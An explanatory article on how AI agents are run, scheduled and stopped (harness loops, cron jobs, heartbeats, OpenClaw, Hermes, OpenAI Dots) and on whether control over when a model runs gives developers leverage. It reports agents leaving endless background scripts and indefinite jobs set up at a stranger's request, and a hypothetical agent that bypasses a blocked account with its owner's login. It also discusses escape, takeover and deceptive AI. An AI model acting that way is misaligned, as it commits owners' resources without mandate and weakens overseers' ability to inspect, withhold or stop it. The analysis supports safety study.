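# AI agents that schedule their own execution or acquire their own compute

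## How an AI agent is started and stopped

An AI agent consists of an AI model and a program that lets the model take actions repeatedly, such as executing commands on a computer, browsing the web or sending email. The model does nothing until some process runs it. For most of the history of chatbots, a person started that process each time by sending a message. Agents can now schedule recurring jobs that start them again later, start other agents, and rent the machines they run on. Often a person has permitted this, but not always. These mechanics matter because whoever controls when a model starts and stops has some control over the model.

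### One call to a model

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The file does nothing until server software loads the weights into the memory of specialised processors and waits for a request. Engineers call these processors, and the machine time on them, compute. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes how software then converts the incoming text into tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text. The model produces new tokens from these, a few at a time, and software turns the new tokens back into text. This process is called inference. After the model produces the last token, the computation for that request ends, and nothing continues in the background.

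The server stays busy with other people's requests. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) describes systems that batch hundreds of unrelated users so that they share each read of the model's weights from memory. A popular model is therefore running almost all the time, and you can tell very little from that about whether a given task is progressing. The more useful unit is the run, which is one continuous period in which a machine executes a model on a task.

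Stored text connects one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which other programs send requests to the company's Claude models, describes that interface as stateless. The caller sends the whole conversation again each time, and can make up the earlier replies attributed to Claude. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation, but such a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Either way, no model keeps running for a chat window left open overnight. Anyone who has the transcript and access to the model can resume the conversation.

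### From single calls to an agent

The harness is the ordinary software that turns single model calls into an agent. It calls the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and determines whether to call the model again. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the term for every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output.

In Bolin's account, each reply from the model is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has this loop.

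Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit gives an example in which a user requests a fix to the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model outputs a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. On the second, the model outputs a request for two files. On the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth, it outputs only text, telling the user that the bug is fixed. The harness called the model four times for one user request. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls in the same way.

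That fourth reply ended the loop because it contained no tool request. GitHub's documentation for its coding agent describes the harness as "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. The model's output does determine when the loop ends, but only because a programmer wrote a rule that treats a reply without a tool request as "finished". The programmer could instead have written a rule that calls the model again after such a reply.

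A model's announcement that it is stopping does not stop it, as an episode in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory and scheduling. One researcher pressed an agent named Ash to leave a chat server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it. It had no mute function, so each incoming message made the harness call the model, and a model produces output when software calls it.

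A run can also be stopped from outside. The documentation of Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, lists cancellation by an external command and limits on turns and tokens. Anthropic's toolkit has caps on turns and spending. A cap of two turns would have stopped the example above before the edit. Without caps, the loop continues until the model finishes, which can take a long time for an instruction like "improve this codebase". Spending can slightly exceed its cap because the harness checks it only after each reply arrives. The last reply can push spending over the cap, as can any subagents (agents that the first agent started) still at work.

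When a conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, the harness summarises the older part and the run continues. Anthropic warns that the summary may drop specific instructions from early in the conversation, so a user who typed "give up after the third attempt" at the start has much less assurance that the run will stop than one who set a cap.

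Stopping an agent does not have to be final, because a program can resume a saved session with its full context, even on another machine, or fork it into two sessions.

### Four decisions behind every run

Someone or something decides when a run starts, how many copies run, whose machines they run on, and when the run stops. In a chat, a person and a developer (the company that makes and hosts the model) make nearly all of these decisions. In the other two cases in the table, more parties share these decisions.

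| | Chat | Coding session | Always-on assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The person, with each message | The person, with the first prompt; the model's tool requests then lead to further calls | A message, a timer, or an event in a connected app |
| Copies | The developer's service, normally one reply per message | The person, or the agent if it may start subagents | The developer, through who may have an assistant and how many tasks it may hold; the agent, within those limits |
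| Machines | The developer's | The harness on the person's computer, the model on the developer's servers | Usually a cloud machine for the harness, and the developer's servers for the model |
| Stop | The reply ends, or the person interrupts it | A reply without a tool request, a cap, or an interruption | Each run ends as in a coding session; the series ends when somebody pauses or deletes it |

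The hardware an agent needs depends on whether its weights run on the same machine as its harness. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, points out that an agent running its own weights needs substantial local hardware, while one that calls a developer's model over the internet can run on a consumer laptop. An agent that calls a developer's model needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a program use an account. Codex attaches one to its requests to the model.

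The user's side of a coding session often includes a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can affect. The sandbox may cover less than the user expects. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, and tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits.

OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are a current example of the always-on assistant. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, keeps working after its user closes the chat, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. In October, OpenAI began letting Dots text their users unprompted (OpenAI, 2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that since December a Dot can also sign in to websites through a password manager. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief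 executive, had told Ortiz that the first release went only to the Pro tier partly because the feature uses so much compute. OpenAI's supply of machines therefore limited how many Dots there could be.

The last row of the table shows the biggest change. In a chat, the AI does nothing after its reply until the person writes again. An always-on assistant may finish a run in two minutes and start another within the hour, because of a scheduled job (a stored instruction to start a program at a set time) or a heartbeat (a regular wake-up to check for work). These keep starting new runs even if someone stops the current one.

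### Who authorised the run

Suppose a shopkeeper asks her AI agent for a report on competitors' prices. The agent runs, delivers the report and stops. This is a developer-initiated run, which means that the developer, or an operator it has authorized, started or specifically approved the run. The operator is the person or firm that sets up an agent and gives it accounts and permissions. Here the shopkeeper is the operator, and the developer authorized her by giving her access to its service.

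She likes the report and tells the agent to keep her informed every week, in whatever way works best. The agent stores a scheduled job, which makes the later Monday reports delegated runs, meaning runs that an agent starts under a general permission from a person. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes the kind of tool she would use. Paying users can have a task repeat as often as every hour, and free users once a day. The limit on active tasks ranges from 3 on the free plan to 15 on Pro. Users can pause or delete any task from a page that lists them all. She may not notice every run, though, because a task can finish without posting an update. Such a run can still use up her allowance, since the model has done the processing.

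Two months later she opens the list and finds a job that checks a supplier's website every hour. She never asked for it.

That alone does not make it unauthorised. OpenAI's help page has an entry for users puzzled by a "Weekly finances update" that they did not create, and the explanation is that connecting a financial account may create the task. The developer set that job up, so its runs are developer-initiated, however surprising they are to the person who gets them. Or the agent may have created the hourly job, and "whatever works best" may stretch far enough to cover it. Then the shopkeeper has a delegated run and a reason to word her instructions more carefully. A run is unauthorised only if nobody with authority started, approved or permitted it. (If such a run also lacks the developer's safety measures, it belongs to what safety researchers call a rogue deployment.)

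It is sometimes unclear whether an agent had permission to schedule its own runs. In one of the tests in *Agents of Chaos*, a person who did not own the agents told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely. That is a trivial number of tokens for an agent, and the job's missing end date is more serious. The owner had given the agents unrestricted access to the command line, and the study had invited people to pressure the agents, so the job was arguably delegated. In an ordinary office it would look unauthorised, because the agent committed the owner's resources indefinitely at a stranger's request. Full access to a machine determines what an agent can do there, but Reid and colleagues also ask that an agent act with a mandate from the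 person or organisation it works for.

It is hard to tell how often agents create jobs that nobody wanted. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues found that their agents hardly ever scheduled work for themselves without explicit instructions. This is weak evidence about agents today, because the scheduler often failed to fire and newer models have since surpassed the ones they used.

The request that reaches the developer's server can look the same in all of these cases, with a valid credential and a block of text. Telling them apart requires a separate record of who asked for what.

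### When the operator knows and the developer does not

The shopkeeper deals with one company, but many agents involve several companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a firm whose customer-service chatbot runs on another firm's model. In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers owned the agents, the cloud company Fly.io rented out the machines, and the models came from Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

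These parties can want different things. When a researcher asked an agent running on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the reply broke off with an "unknown error", as it had on another politically sensitive subject. Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the provider. If they are right, the developer's side stopped a computation that the operator wanted to continue.

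More often, an agent does what its operator wants, but the developer knows little about it. A developer that hosts a model receives the text of each request, but does not learn from this whether a person or a timer sent it, or everything the harness does between calls. Some OpenAI customers choose an arrangement under which, as Bolin explains, the company does not store their data, so it has less to examine afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model need not receive anything when it is used. An operator can run it every hour for a year on their own machine, and the developer may never hear of these runs, even though they are authorised.

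### Code that keeps running without a model

Processes that an agent starts can also keep running after the agent's own run ends. In another test on Ash, a researcher asked it to write the time of its latest check into a file and then watch the file for staleness. The researcher hoped to trap it in a loop, since every check would change the file. Ash instead wrote two small scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and started both in the background. It declared "Setup Complete!", though neither script had a stopping condition.

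No model was running at that point. The scripts were ordinary code that could not form a plan, and they used a little of the owner's processor time. They would have kept running if Ash had lost access to its model, and a count of model runs would have missed them. Flux's recurring job may have started the model each time it ran, because OpenClaw's scheduler can open a new session with the agent whenever a job comes due. Such a job is a few lines of ordinary code. Deleting those lines ends the series, but stopping the model between sessions does not prevent the next one.

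The researcher then asked Ash what would happen with ten such files instead of one. Ash correctly answered that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to kill later. It left its two scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.

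## Why control over when a model runs gives developers leverage

One hourly job that nobody asked for does a shopkeeper little harm. Such jobs matter mainly because they bear on a hopeful argument about AI:

1. A model acts only when some process runs it.
2. The developer decides when that happens.
3. Between runs, the developer can inspect the model, correct it, or withhold it (that is, not run it again).
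4. So the developer can deal with the model's mistakes one at a time, and safety does not all depend on a "first critical try".

Suppose a coding model wipes a customer's database in March. The developer reads the transcript, retrains the model, tests it on copies of the same situation and deploys a new version in April. If the fix is poor, the developer repeats the process. The model didn't have to be fully trustworthy in March, as long as its mistakes left people able to try again.

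### What a first critical try is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, used the phrase in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The worry is that an AI that could kill everyone will have to be used for a first time, and if that goes badly enough, nobody will be left to try again.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) defines the first critical try as the first time AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. From then on, people are safe from a takeover only if the AI chooses not to carry one out, whereas earlier it could not have succeeded. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when this has happened.

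The advantage could belong to more than one system. Carlsmith also considers agents that coordinate, and agents that each grab power separately without ever communicating. Timing matters a great deal for the separate agents, because people can deal with mistakes one at a time only if the mistakes are spread out. If one agent escapes from its developer six months after another, people may have regained full control in between, but they may not have if the gap is a few days.

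People sometimes get hard things right on the first attempt. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which he says succeeded because engineers had practised where less was at stake. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, doubts that such practice carries over to AI. Lending somebody ten dollars does not tell you whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing. Likewise, an AI in a survivable experiment cannot take over, and if it reasons well it will know this.

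Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought the disagreement was one of degree. Both sides accept that developers learn something from weaker models, but they differ over whether it is enough. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky's historical examples could not settle how much of that learning carries over to stronger models, which seems fair. The dispute still shows a limit of the leverage argument. Control over when a model runs gives a developer more tries before the critical one and may postpone it, but does not ensure that it goes well.

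### Who really decides when a model runs

The first premise is nearly a fact about computers, but a model's effects can outlast its run. The scripts that Ash left running in *Agents of Chaos* are a small example. People can also continue a model's work after it stops. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, who follows its instructions for making some miraculous new technology. Alice cannot fully understand what she is building, since no human could have designed it. If the developer switched the model off once Alice had the plans, she would go on building.

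The second premise is true of access but mostly false of timing. A developer decides who may use its model, but operators, their timers and their agents determine when most runs happen. The developer of an open-weight model gives up control over access too. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it on any sufficiently powerful machine, so a developer's control over running the model depends on its computer security.

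### Inspecting and correcting a model between runs

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended something close to the third premise in *AI is easy to control* (2023), an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay's main passages in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose and Pope argued that developers control everything an AI reads or sees, and can reset its memory between experiments so that it never adapts to the experimenters. They also argued that training changes an AI's internal workings directly, whereas parents can only influence a child's brain from outside. They expected each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next, perhaps indefinitely.

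Much of this is about training models more than running them. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose came closer to the leverage argument by arguing that developers can cut an AI's reasoning short whenever they want, make it explain itself in human language, or roll it back to an earlier state.

Byrnes had objected that a person lying in bed can work out something important about string theory without any new input, so controlling what an AI sees does not control what it thinks. Belrose's answer seems good enough here, as long as the developer runs the machines. Byrnes also expects future AIs whose weights change as they work, so a system in use will no longer be quite the one the developer tested. Belrose would include this learning in the tests. That helps with testing, but a reset would lose much more, because rolling back an assistant that has spent a year learning a firm's business erases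 what it learned. For AI trained like the language models of 2023, Byrnes found many of the optimistic claims plausible, along with the pessimistic ones.

Other researchers raised problems that also apply to language models. Sam Marks agreed that developers have many advantages over anyone trying to influence a human, but worried that training on human ratings rewards whatever looks good to the raters. The coding model that returns in April might still wipe databases, but have learned to falsely blame a disk fault.

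Ryan Greenblatt thought the claim about successive generations would hold if each generation could make sure that the next had the right goals. It does not clearly hold if developers can only monitor and safeguard the next generation well enough to prevent a catastrophe while they use it. If every AI smarter than humans is deceptive and waits until its tasks are too hard for people to check, the safeguards would work until that point and then fail. Control over when a model runs is a safeguard of this weaker kind, because it restricts what the model can do without changing its goals.

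Developers can also lose the means of correcting a system. Yudkowsky's example is Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars that could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to manage its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could not receive another update, and NASA never regained contact. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply to Belrose and Pope, raises the same worry about AI, that a developer who gets a lethal system wrong cannot press the thumbs-down button, retrain it and try again.

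### Whether developers would use the power

Byrnes's most important objection is that people may not use a technical solution for controlling AI, even though an easy one might exist. Somebody who badly wants more efficient solar cells, or to win a war, may decide the best way is to build an AI that wants the same thing just as badly. Others will loosen the controls out of curiosity, or because they think it is wrong to make AIs with no aspirations of their own. Belrose's comment answers the technical objections but not this one.

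Yudkowsky and Soares are blunter. Asked whether developers could keep an AI confined, they begin their answer with "They won't." They say an AI whose computers were buried in a dozen metres of concrete would be "safe, but useless". Developers want an AI to invent things and make money, so they connect it to the internet, let it run code and offer it their customers' email. A company that refused would lose out to a more reckless one. As evidence that the remaining limits are weak, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks for connecting language models to other programs. Nineteen of the vulnerabilities let an attacker run code remotely.

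The prediction about access has held up well, as always-on assistants like OpenAI's Dots show. But a developer has many options between sealing a model off completely and giving it complete freedom. It can run the model only for some kinds of work, or require a person to review the results before the next run. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that any channel through which an AI can do good is also one through which it can do harm. That is hard to dispute for a superintelligence whose inventions nobody can check, but it is a weaker objection for an agent that compares suppliers' prices, because a partial restriction can remove much of the risk and keep most of the benefit.

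### Notes, long runs and late warnings

Resetting a model between runs doesn't remove plans stored elsewhere. Many agents keep notes in files for later runs to read. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent finds that a supplier has blocked its account, and writes in its notes: "Use the owner's login instead." The next Monday, a new run reads the note and uses the owner's login. A reviewer who saw only the second transcript would see an agent following an instruction, but not that an earlier run wrote it. If the developer replaced the model over the weekend, the new model would read the same note.

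Notes in plain language are much easier to inspect than weights, but they are often stored on the operator's machine, where the developer may never see them and the operator may not think to look.

A dangerous tendency can also persist without any notes. Copies of a model with the same weights tend to respond similarly to the same situation, so a model disposed to seize a certain kind of opportunity can do so without remembering an earlier decision. Carlsmith suggests that a war or a natural disaster could give many agents a reason to seek power at about the same time, even if they had never communicated.

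Pauses between runs don't prevent harm that an agent completes within a single run. An agent with access to a bank account can make a transfer in the first minute. Belrose is right that a developer can interrupt it, but a person or program has to be watching during that minute. Frequent short runs cause a similar problem. Someone who checks an hourly job once a week reviews 168 runs at once, and by then later runs may have built on a mistake in the first.

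One commenter on Yudkowsky's post described this as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems on course. Control can fail when a system drifts faster than its controller can correct it, or when the controller doesn't notice the drift. Mars Observer, another NASA probe, probably exploded when its engine restarted after eleven months of flight. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked and collected in its pipes during the flight. The engineers had a working radio link for nearly all of that time, but no sign that they needed to intervene.

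A developer can be in the same position, with an excellent way of stopping a model but no apparent reason to use it, because a model with a hidden fault can produce transcripts just like those of a sound one. Developers who wait for evidence before stopping a model will therefore miss some faults. One alternative is to pause the model at fixed points, whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

### Anthropic's delays and their price

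Anthropic adopted pauses of this kind in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. He then announced the company's measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

One measure concerned pretraining, the long first stage of training. Unlike the runs discussed so far, which use an existing model, pretraining creates a new model's weights. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its goals and behaviour match what its makers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage about it. *Anthropic CEO reveals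 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the work further if necessary.

Under the other measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company can still use the model for other work during that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models without human involvement.

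Because the 14-day wait applies to every such model, it starts even if nobody has noticed a danger, which is an advantage over a stop button. But the wait helps only if people use it to examine the model, and a fault they miss at first may well go unnoticed for the full 14 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude is absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing else advances during the waits. The waits would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

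The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects in more detail. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays to two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
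| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, which Amodei proposes as law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The delay happens once and the rest of Anthropic's research continues, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that not running a finished model can matter more than delaying the training of the next one.

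The measures do have drawbacks. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from the teams that advance its models. Customers kept access to the existing models. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was a sacrifice, because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and need its machines for the later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham.

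The more a developer depends on its models, the more it loses by withholding them. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, that AI models had come to write most of the code at major AI companies. If Anthropic keeps its newest model out of capabilities research for two weeks, the previous model can go on writing code, and the company loses only the newest model's advantage over it. If Anthropic stopped running all of its models, it would lose the source of most of its code. Withholding only the newest model is therefore enough when a fault is new in that model. A fault that the older models share would require withholding them all, and the company would lose more by doing so as it hands over more of its work.

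Amodei does not propose stopping AI development, which he considers "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes, however, that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. If the law required a waiting period, each company would lose less ground by waiting, because its competitors would have to wait too.

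### How agents' new abilities weaken these powers

An agent that can start its own runs, start other agents or obtain machines makes each of the developer's powers harder to use, some more than others.

| What the agent can do | Power it weakens most | How |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule its own runs | Deciding when a run starts | The next run begins on a timer, whether or not anyone has looked at the last one |
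| Start subagents | Inspecting and correcting | Many runs happen at once, so people can read a smaller share of them, and a mistake can spread before anyone finds it |
| Acquire compute | Withholding | If only the harness moves to new machines, the developer can still refuse its calls to the model; if the weights move too, it cannot |

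## Scheduled jobs and wake-ups

The timer that starts an agent's next run is ordinary software. Unix computers have long used a program named cron to run backups and send reports overnight, so people often call a scheduled job a cron job. Agent schedulers work much the same way, except that the stored instruction is a request in plain language and the timer starts a harness, a program that calls a model.

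### From a stored job to a finished run

Hermes Agent, an assistant program from the AI company Nous Research, makes a good example because its makers describe the scheduler in such detail. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* prints the record of a job named "Daily briefing". It contains a prompt ("Summarize today's AI news and funding rounds"), a schedule (9 a.m. every day), the Telegram chat that should get the result, and a count of 42 completed runs. The field for a maximum number of runs is empty, so the job has no end. It works like this:

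1. The harness writes the record to a file on disk.
2. Every 60 seconds, the scheduler reads the file and picks out the jobs whose next run time has arrived.
3. For each of these, it starts a new agent session with no earlier conversation and passes the stored prompt to the model.
4. The agent works as it would in any other run, and the harness sends the final reply to the Telegram chat.
5. The scheduler records whether the run succeeded, sets the next run time to 9 a.m. tomorrow and saves the file.

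(In practice the scheduler moves the next run time forward provisionally before the run starts. Otherwise a crash halfway through could set off the same run again at every restart.)

Only the fourth step needs a model. OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, also schedules jobs without a model. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler runs in the Gateway, "not inside the model". The Gateway is a program that has to stay running on the operator's machine for schedules to fire. If a developer withholds its model, the runs fail but the jobs stay on disk. A Hermes job that isn't tied to one model can also fall back on other providers if the operator has listed any, so its runs can continue even if one developer withholds its model.

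A scheduled job can also survive the machine being switched off. If the computer that runs the daily briefing is off at 9 a.m. and comes back on at 10.30, Hermes runs the job late. If the computer is off for three days, Hermes by default runs the job once on its return to cover all the missed runs. Docker, by contrast, offers a scheduler for agents that runs jobs only while the session is running and loses its schedules at a restart. Anthropic offers cloud tasks for its coding agent, Claude Code, that run while the user's computer is off. In a hosted service from Nous Research, the agent's own process can stop completely between jobs, leaving no running agent to find, and the company's servers start it again when a job is due.

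Stopping a run and stopping a schedule also take different commands. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, pausing a job prevents later runs but lets the current one finish, while cancelling ends the current run but leaves the schedule in place. To stop both, a person can use both commands or remove the job, which also stops any run in progress.

### Clocks, calendars and incoming messages

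| Kind of trigger | Example | Runs it produces |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | In 30 minutes | 1 |
| Interval | Every two hours | 12 a day |
| Calendar | 9 a.m. on weekdays | 5 a week |
| Event | An email arrives | Depends on how many emails arrive |

Calendar schedules use five fields, for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* warns that the expression `0 9 15 * 1` runs a job at 9 a.m. on every 15th and also on every Monday, or five to six times a month. It is easily misread as 9 a.m. on the 15th only if that day is a Monday, which happens at most once a month. The extra runs are unwanted but not unauthorised, because they follow from a schedule that somebody stored.

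With an event trigger, the timing depends on whoever can cause the event. OpenClaw can start a run when a command finishes, when a certain word appears in a log file, or when another service sends it a web request with the right authentication token. Hermes can start one when somebody comments on a proposed code change. If an agent started a run for every incoming email, any stranger could trigger it and use up its owner's tokens by sending an email. OpenClaw's *Automation* recommends checking the sender first and reading the message in an isolated session.

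OpenClaw can run a small script every 30 seconds to test a condition, such as whether the automatic tests on a code change have new results, and call the model only when the condition holds. If it never holds, OpenClaw can make 2,880 checks a day without calling the model. Checks that don't meet the condition leave nothing in the run history. If an agent's whole task turns out to be comparing one number with a limit, such as reporting when a disk is 85% full, the software can offer to replace the agent with a script, according to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*.

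### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is an interval job with an open-ended prompt. In OpenClaw's original design, the Gateway called the model every 30 minutes by default and prompted it to read a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed attention, the model was supposed to reply with a set code word, which the harness kept out of the chat. Otherwise, the agent could answer an email, run a script or message its owner.

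An agent that runs every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day. If its owner checks the results only at breakfast, and the first run after breakfast sends a supplier the wrong order, another 47 runs will start before she looks again. Any of them may treat the order as settled. Limiting the heartbeat to the hours between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. would cut the total to 28 runs a day.

Hiding the quiet replies spares the owner dozens of useless messages a day. But unless she opens the transcript, she can't tell whether there was no problem or the agent missed one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* reports that ChatGPT's scheduled research tasks also alert the user only when something has changed.

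Heartbeats can use a lot of tokens. By OpenClaw's estimate, each one takes about 100,000 tokens if the harness sends the full conversation history, and 2,000–5,000 if each run starts fresh. At 48 runs a day, sending the full history takes about 4.8 million tokens, compared with at most 240,000 when each run starts fresh.

OpenClaw has since turned heartbeats into ordinary recurring jobs that the owner can edit, and it no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. A new installation still comes with one proactive check.

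OpenAI's Dots do something similar for a much larger market. When the user isn't working with a Dot, it uses read-only tools to read the apps they have connected and look for ways to help, which OpenAI calls "proactive research". *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's example of an early tester whose Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

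OpenAI had built the Dot to look for work in the background, and the model picked out the missing invoice without being asked about it. The tester then decided whether to send it. The read-only tools and the approval step let the person control what the Dot does to the outside world, but not how often it looks or what it looks for. More people now have such an agent, because OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Ortiz reports that the company credits more efficient models for the extension.

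### Where the initiative passes to the agent

A heartbeat gives the agent little control over its later runs as long as a person writes the checklist and sets the interval. The agent gains more control once its output can change what those runs do or when they happen.

The simplest way for an agent to schedule its own work was to edit its checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, a normal file in the agent's folder that it could rewrite if its owner asked. For owners who wanted the agent to do this without being asked, OpenClaw suggested a standing instruction: "If the checklist becomes stale, update HEARTBEAT.md with a better one." An agent with that instruction decides for itself when the checklist is stale. Shapira and colleagues describe how an agent could use the file to pursue a longer project. To set up an email account, for instance, it could write the intermediate steps into the file, work on them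 at each heartbeat, and add steps as it ran into obstacles. Current versions no longer have the file, but each job can have a small store of notes that its own runs can write to, so an agent can still leave itself instructions.

The agent may also have a tool for managing jobs directly. In Hermes, the model can use this tool to create, change, pause, run and remove jobs. OpenClaw has a similar tool, and can also let the agent propose during a run when the next check should happen, within the job's limits. If an owner starts a repeating task in chat without giving an interval, the agent can choose any interval from one minute to one hour, which means anywhere from about 1,440 runs a day to 24. These are all delegated runs because the owner approved the task, but the agent determines how many there are.

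Both programs have safeguards, but some are stronger than others. When a user keeps asking for the same thing, OpenClaw's prompt tells the model to offer a schedule, describe it in an ordinary sentence and wait for a yes. The agent then creates the job, runs it once as a test and removes it if the test fails. OpenClaw describes this routine as guidance for the model, and a model that ignored it could create the job without asking unless the operator's tool settings prevented it. The description the user approves may also be wrong. For example, the agent might promise a report "on the 15th, if it's a Monday" but store `0 9 15 * 1`, which under standard cron rules runs on the 15th of each month and also on every Monday.

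OpenClaw has a firmer check for jobs that keep a command running to watch its output. An operator can require approval for each job, and the Gateway then doesn't save the job until a person approves it. The model can't skip this step because ordinary code enforces it. But one approval lasts for the life of the job, which restarts by itself after interruptions until somebody disables it.

By default, Hermes withholds the job tool from scheduled runs to prevent "runaway scheduling loops". If every run of a daily job created another daily job like itself, one job would become 1,024 after ten days. An operator can lift the restriction, and Nous Research suggests uses for this, such as a "cron librarian" that tidies up the other jobs. Even with the restriction on, a scheduled agent that can write to files on the same machine may be able to add a job without the tool, because the list of jobs is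 an editable file.

It can be hard to tell afterwards who created a job. In Hermes, a job created by a scheduled run goes into the same list as the user's own jobs, with no special ownership, and the sample record has no field for its creator. The user can easily delete the job, but it is harder to recognise as the agent's. OpenClaw now records owners and creators, although some older jobs have neither.

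OpenClaw also had an optional feature, inferred commitments, that scheduled follow-ups nobody had explicitly requested. It picked out things to follow up on from normal conversations, and the heartbeat delivered the reminders. The project removed the feature in August 2026 and now tells users to create an explicit job instead.

### Prompts that outlive their reasons

Suppose the shopkeeper from the earlier examples needs a coffee grinder that her supplier has run out of. She tells her agent to check the supplier's website every hour and order one when it is back in stock. On Tuesday she buys a grinder elsewhere and deletes the chat.

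Deleting a chat in ChatGPT pauses the scheduled task tied to it, CMOtech US reports, but in OpenClaw the job stays active and she has to disable it separately. The program warns her about this when she deletes the conversation. Archiving the conversation would have disabled the job. If she ignores the warning and leaves the job active, a second grinder may arrive in three weeks.

This can happen without any mistake by the agent. Each run receives the prompt as she wrote it, which doesn't mention Tuesday's purchase. A scheduled run in Hermes starts without any earlier conversation, and the agent can't ask a clarifying question, so Nous Research advises users to write self-contained prompts. Hermes does load the agent's long-term memory, so it might notice the change if she had mentioned the purchase and the agent had saved that information. Otherwise the order goes ahead under the permission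 she gave and never withdrew, so the run is delegated even though she would have said no if asked that morning.

A recurring job that stops only when it succeeds will keep running if success becomes impossible. Hermes lets a recurring job remove itself after reporting, which suits a request like "watch for the grinder, tell me once, then stop". But if the supplier discontinues that model, the grinder never comes back in stock and the job never removes itself. An expiry date would stop the job in that case.

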